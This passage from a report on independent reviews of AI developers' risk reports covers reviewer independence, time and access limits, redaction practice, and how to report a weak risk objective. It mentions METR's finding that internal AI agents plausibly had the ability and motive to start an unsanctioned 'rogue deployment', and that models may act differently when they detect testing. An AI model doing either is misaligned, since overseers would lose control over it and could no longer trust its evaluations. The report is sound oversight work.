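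Two other reviews from 2026 also focused on evidence. The outside group MCNAIR (2026) examined how Anthropic assessed whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could replace or substantially speed up expert researchers working on chemical and biological weapons. It encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with outsiders, run more trials with people and conduct independent risk assessments.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR built its own argument about AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which made it less dependent on each company's choice of questions. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises, it concluded that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. Someone still has to decide how much risk of a rogue deployment to accept.

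### Money, time and weak tests

Developers usually choose their reviewers, and even reviewers they don't pay depend on them. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but they give it access to unreleased models and free computing. It has disclosed that this encourages "a cordial relationship", that it shares a building with some AI company staff, and that some of its own staff have close personal relationships with people at those companies. The consulting firm Accenture has a more obvious conflict of interest, because it agreed to evaluate Anthropic while also promoting Anthropic's products to businesses. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* describes both cases. Bloomfield, who worked on the Google DeepMind review, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the developers during their careers.

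Reviewers often have very little time. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before its release but received four, so it had to test less than planned. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research told NPR that evaluators commonly get 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. In that time, they may be able to run a set of tests but can hardly question the objective behind them.

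Access to staff matters as much as access to the model, because employees may know that a company's account is incomplete. During the 2025 pilot, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen their employer's answers to its list of assumptions. It interviewed only one such employee before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

Staff may also be afraid to talk to reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Whoever is right, reviewers need written rules on what employees may tell them.

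Even with enough time and access, the tests are weak evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that test results apply much beyond the settings in which testers observed the model. Some models can also tell when they are being tested and might behave differently. Still, Mallen thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not pursue long-term goals beyond their immediate tasks. A reviewer can reach useful conclusions, but should be reluctant to certify that a model meets a limit as strict as 10⁻⁷.

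### Who decides what reviewers publish?

Anthropic could have vetoed both of METR's 2026 reviews of its reports but did not. METR says the only change it made for confidentiality was rewording one minor point about how Opus 4.6 differed from its predecessor. A right of veto is still a problem, because readers normally never learn about reviews that a company has blocked. METR was allowed to say publicly that it was working on these two, so people could have noticed if either had not appeared.

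By October, Anthropic and OpenAI had promised to accept more scrutiny but were still negotiating its terms. Amodei had promised in September to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic, and Altman had said that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters article carried by NDTV. Jefferson Public Radio reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators had signed a letter urging companies to use evaluators with full editorial control. The signatories also wanted several groups to have the same access as a company's own safety staff.

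On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company computers and access to internal systems, much as its own risk assessment teams do. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally protected communications or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents or company practices, but it can remove information in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing what was removed.

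These terms do not apply to everyone. Anthropic is creating three levels of access:

- Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio started there, with a review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter in Anthropic's August risk report.
- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without approval, apart from redactions that they can challenge.
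- METR, at the highest level, has similar publication rights and access like an employee's.

OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors and would announce details within weeks.

Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") reports that Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, while admitting the comparison is imperfect. One important difference is that a bank examiner works for a public authority, which can require the bank to take less risk. METR can criticise Anthropic's objective in public but has no power to change it.

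Companies have good reasons to withhold some details. A full account of how testers got past a safeguard could help criminals do the same, and disclosing training methods could help competitors build dangerous models sooner. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, but redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the missing details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

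METR's method for judging redactions helps separate such reasons from embarrassment. METR considers how much the company removed, whether the stated reason is true, whether secrecy is worth the loss of transparency, and whether the missing passage affects any disagreement between METR and the company. In the March review, METR found all five redactions reasonable overall, though it thought the company could have published part of one passage with little harm. An opinion article in the Financial Express suggests that an independent security expert could decide what to withhold, while the public report would still record the evaluator's conclusion and any important disagreement.

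Developers should rarely need to keep a safety objective secret. Publishing a risk limit, such as 10⁻³, or the list of harms it covers would not help an attacker. The exact laboratory tasks behind a capability threshold could be sensitive, but a reviewer can describe the threshold without them. If a developer wants to redact the level of risk it accepts, the reviewer should object publicly.

### How to report a weak objective

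A reviewer who finds a weak objective should first name the defect precisely enough for the developer to fix it. In the example at the start of this section, instead of writing only that the objective is inadequate, the reviewer could write that the developer gives no reason for a limit of 10⁻³ and ignores the combined risk from similar models. A technical reviewer can identify these defects, as well as undefined terms, missing harms and thresholds that do not follow from the risk limit, without deciding how much risk is acceptable.

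The reviewer should then test whether the conclusion would still hold under a stricter objective. The reviewer should preferably use several published limits, because picking just one could be a way of promoting a personal preference. The specialists in the example estimated an added probability of 3 × 10⁻⁵, with a range from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁴.

| Yearly limit for 1,000 or more deaths | Where it comes from | Does the model meet it? |
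|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | The developer | Yes |
| 10⁻⁴ | The British "unacceptable" line for transporting dangerous substances | Probably, but the evidence doesn't show it |
| 10⁻⁶ | The British "acceptable" line for the same activity | No, even with the lowest estimate |
| 10⁻⁷ | The sketch by Buhl and colleagues | No, even with the lowest estimate |

The reviewer's verdict therefore depends on which limit applies. The model meets the developer's limit, might meet one ten times stricter (10⁻⁴), and fails one a thousand times stricter (10⁻⁶). Better evidence could settle whether the model meets the 10⁻⁴ limit, but meeting the 10⁻⁶ limit would require a safer model or stronger safeguards. If the model had met every limit in the table, the defect in the developer's objective would give little reason to delay this release, but the developer would still need to fix it before the next one.

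When an objective is too vague to test, the reviewer can supply a definition, as Barrett and colleagues did. The review should state that the definition is the reviewer's own and list any findings that would change under a different one. A reviewer of Anthropic's reports could similarly ask what probability the company means by "very low" and, if it won't say, give separate verdicts for two or three possible probabilities.

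Finally, the reviewer should refer the choice between the limits to a body with the authority to make it. In the EU, the reviewer could write to the AI Office. In California, where no public body can replace a developer's limit, the reviewer could write to legislators and publish the question. The company's board could tighten the limit in the meantime. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request an outside review of a risk report. Zvi (2026) points out in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not done so for the August 2026 report.

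The question in the referral should be one that people without technical training can answer. In the example, the question would be whether the model's benefits justify adding between 3 and 300 in a million to the yearly chance of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. The referral should also describe who would benefit, who would bear the risk, and what it would cost to reduce that risk. If the developer releases the model before anyone answers, the reviewer should report that no public authority has accepted the risk.
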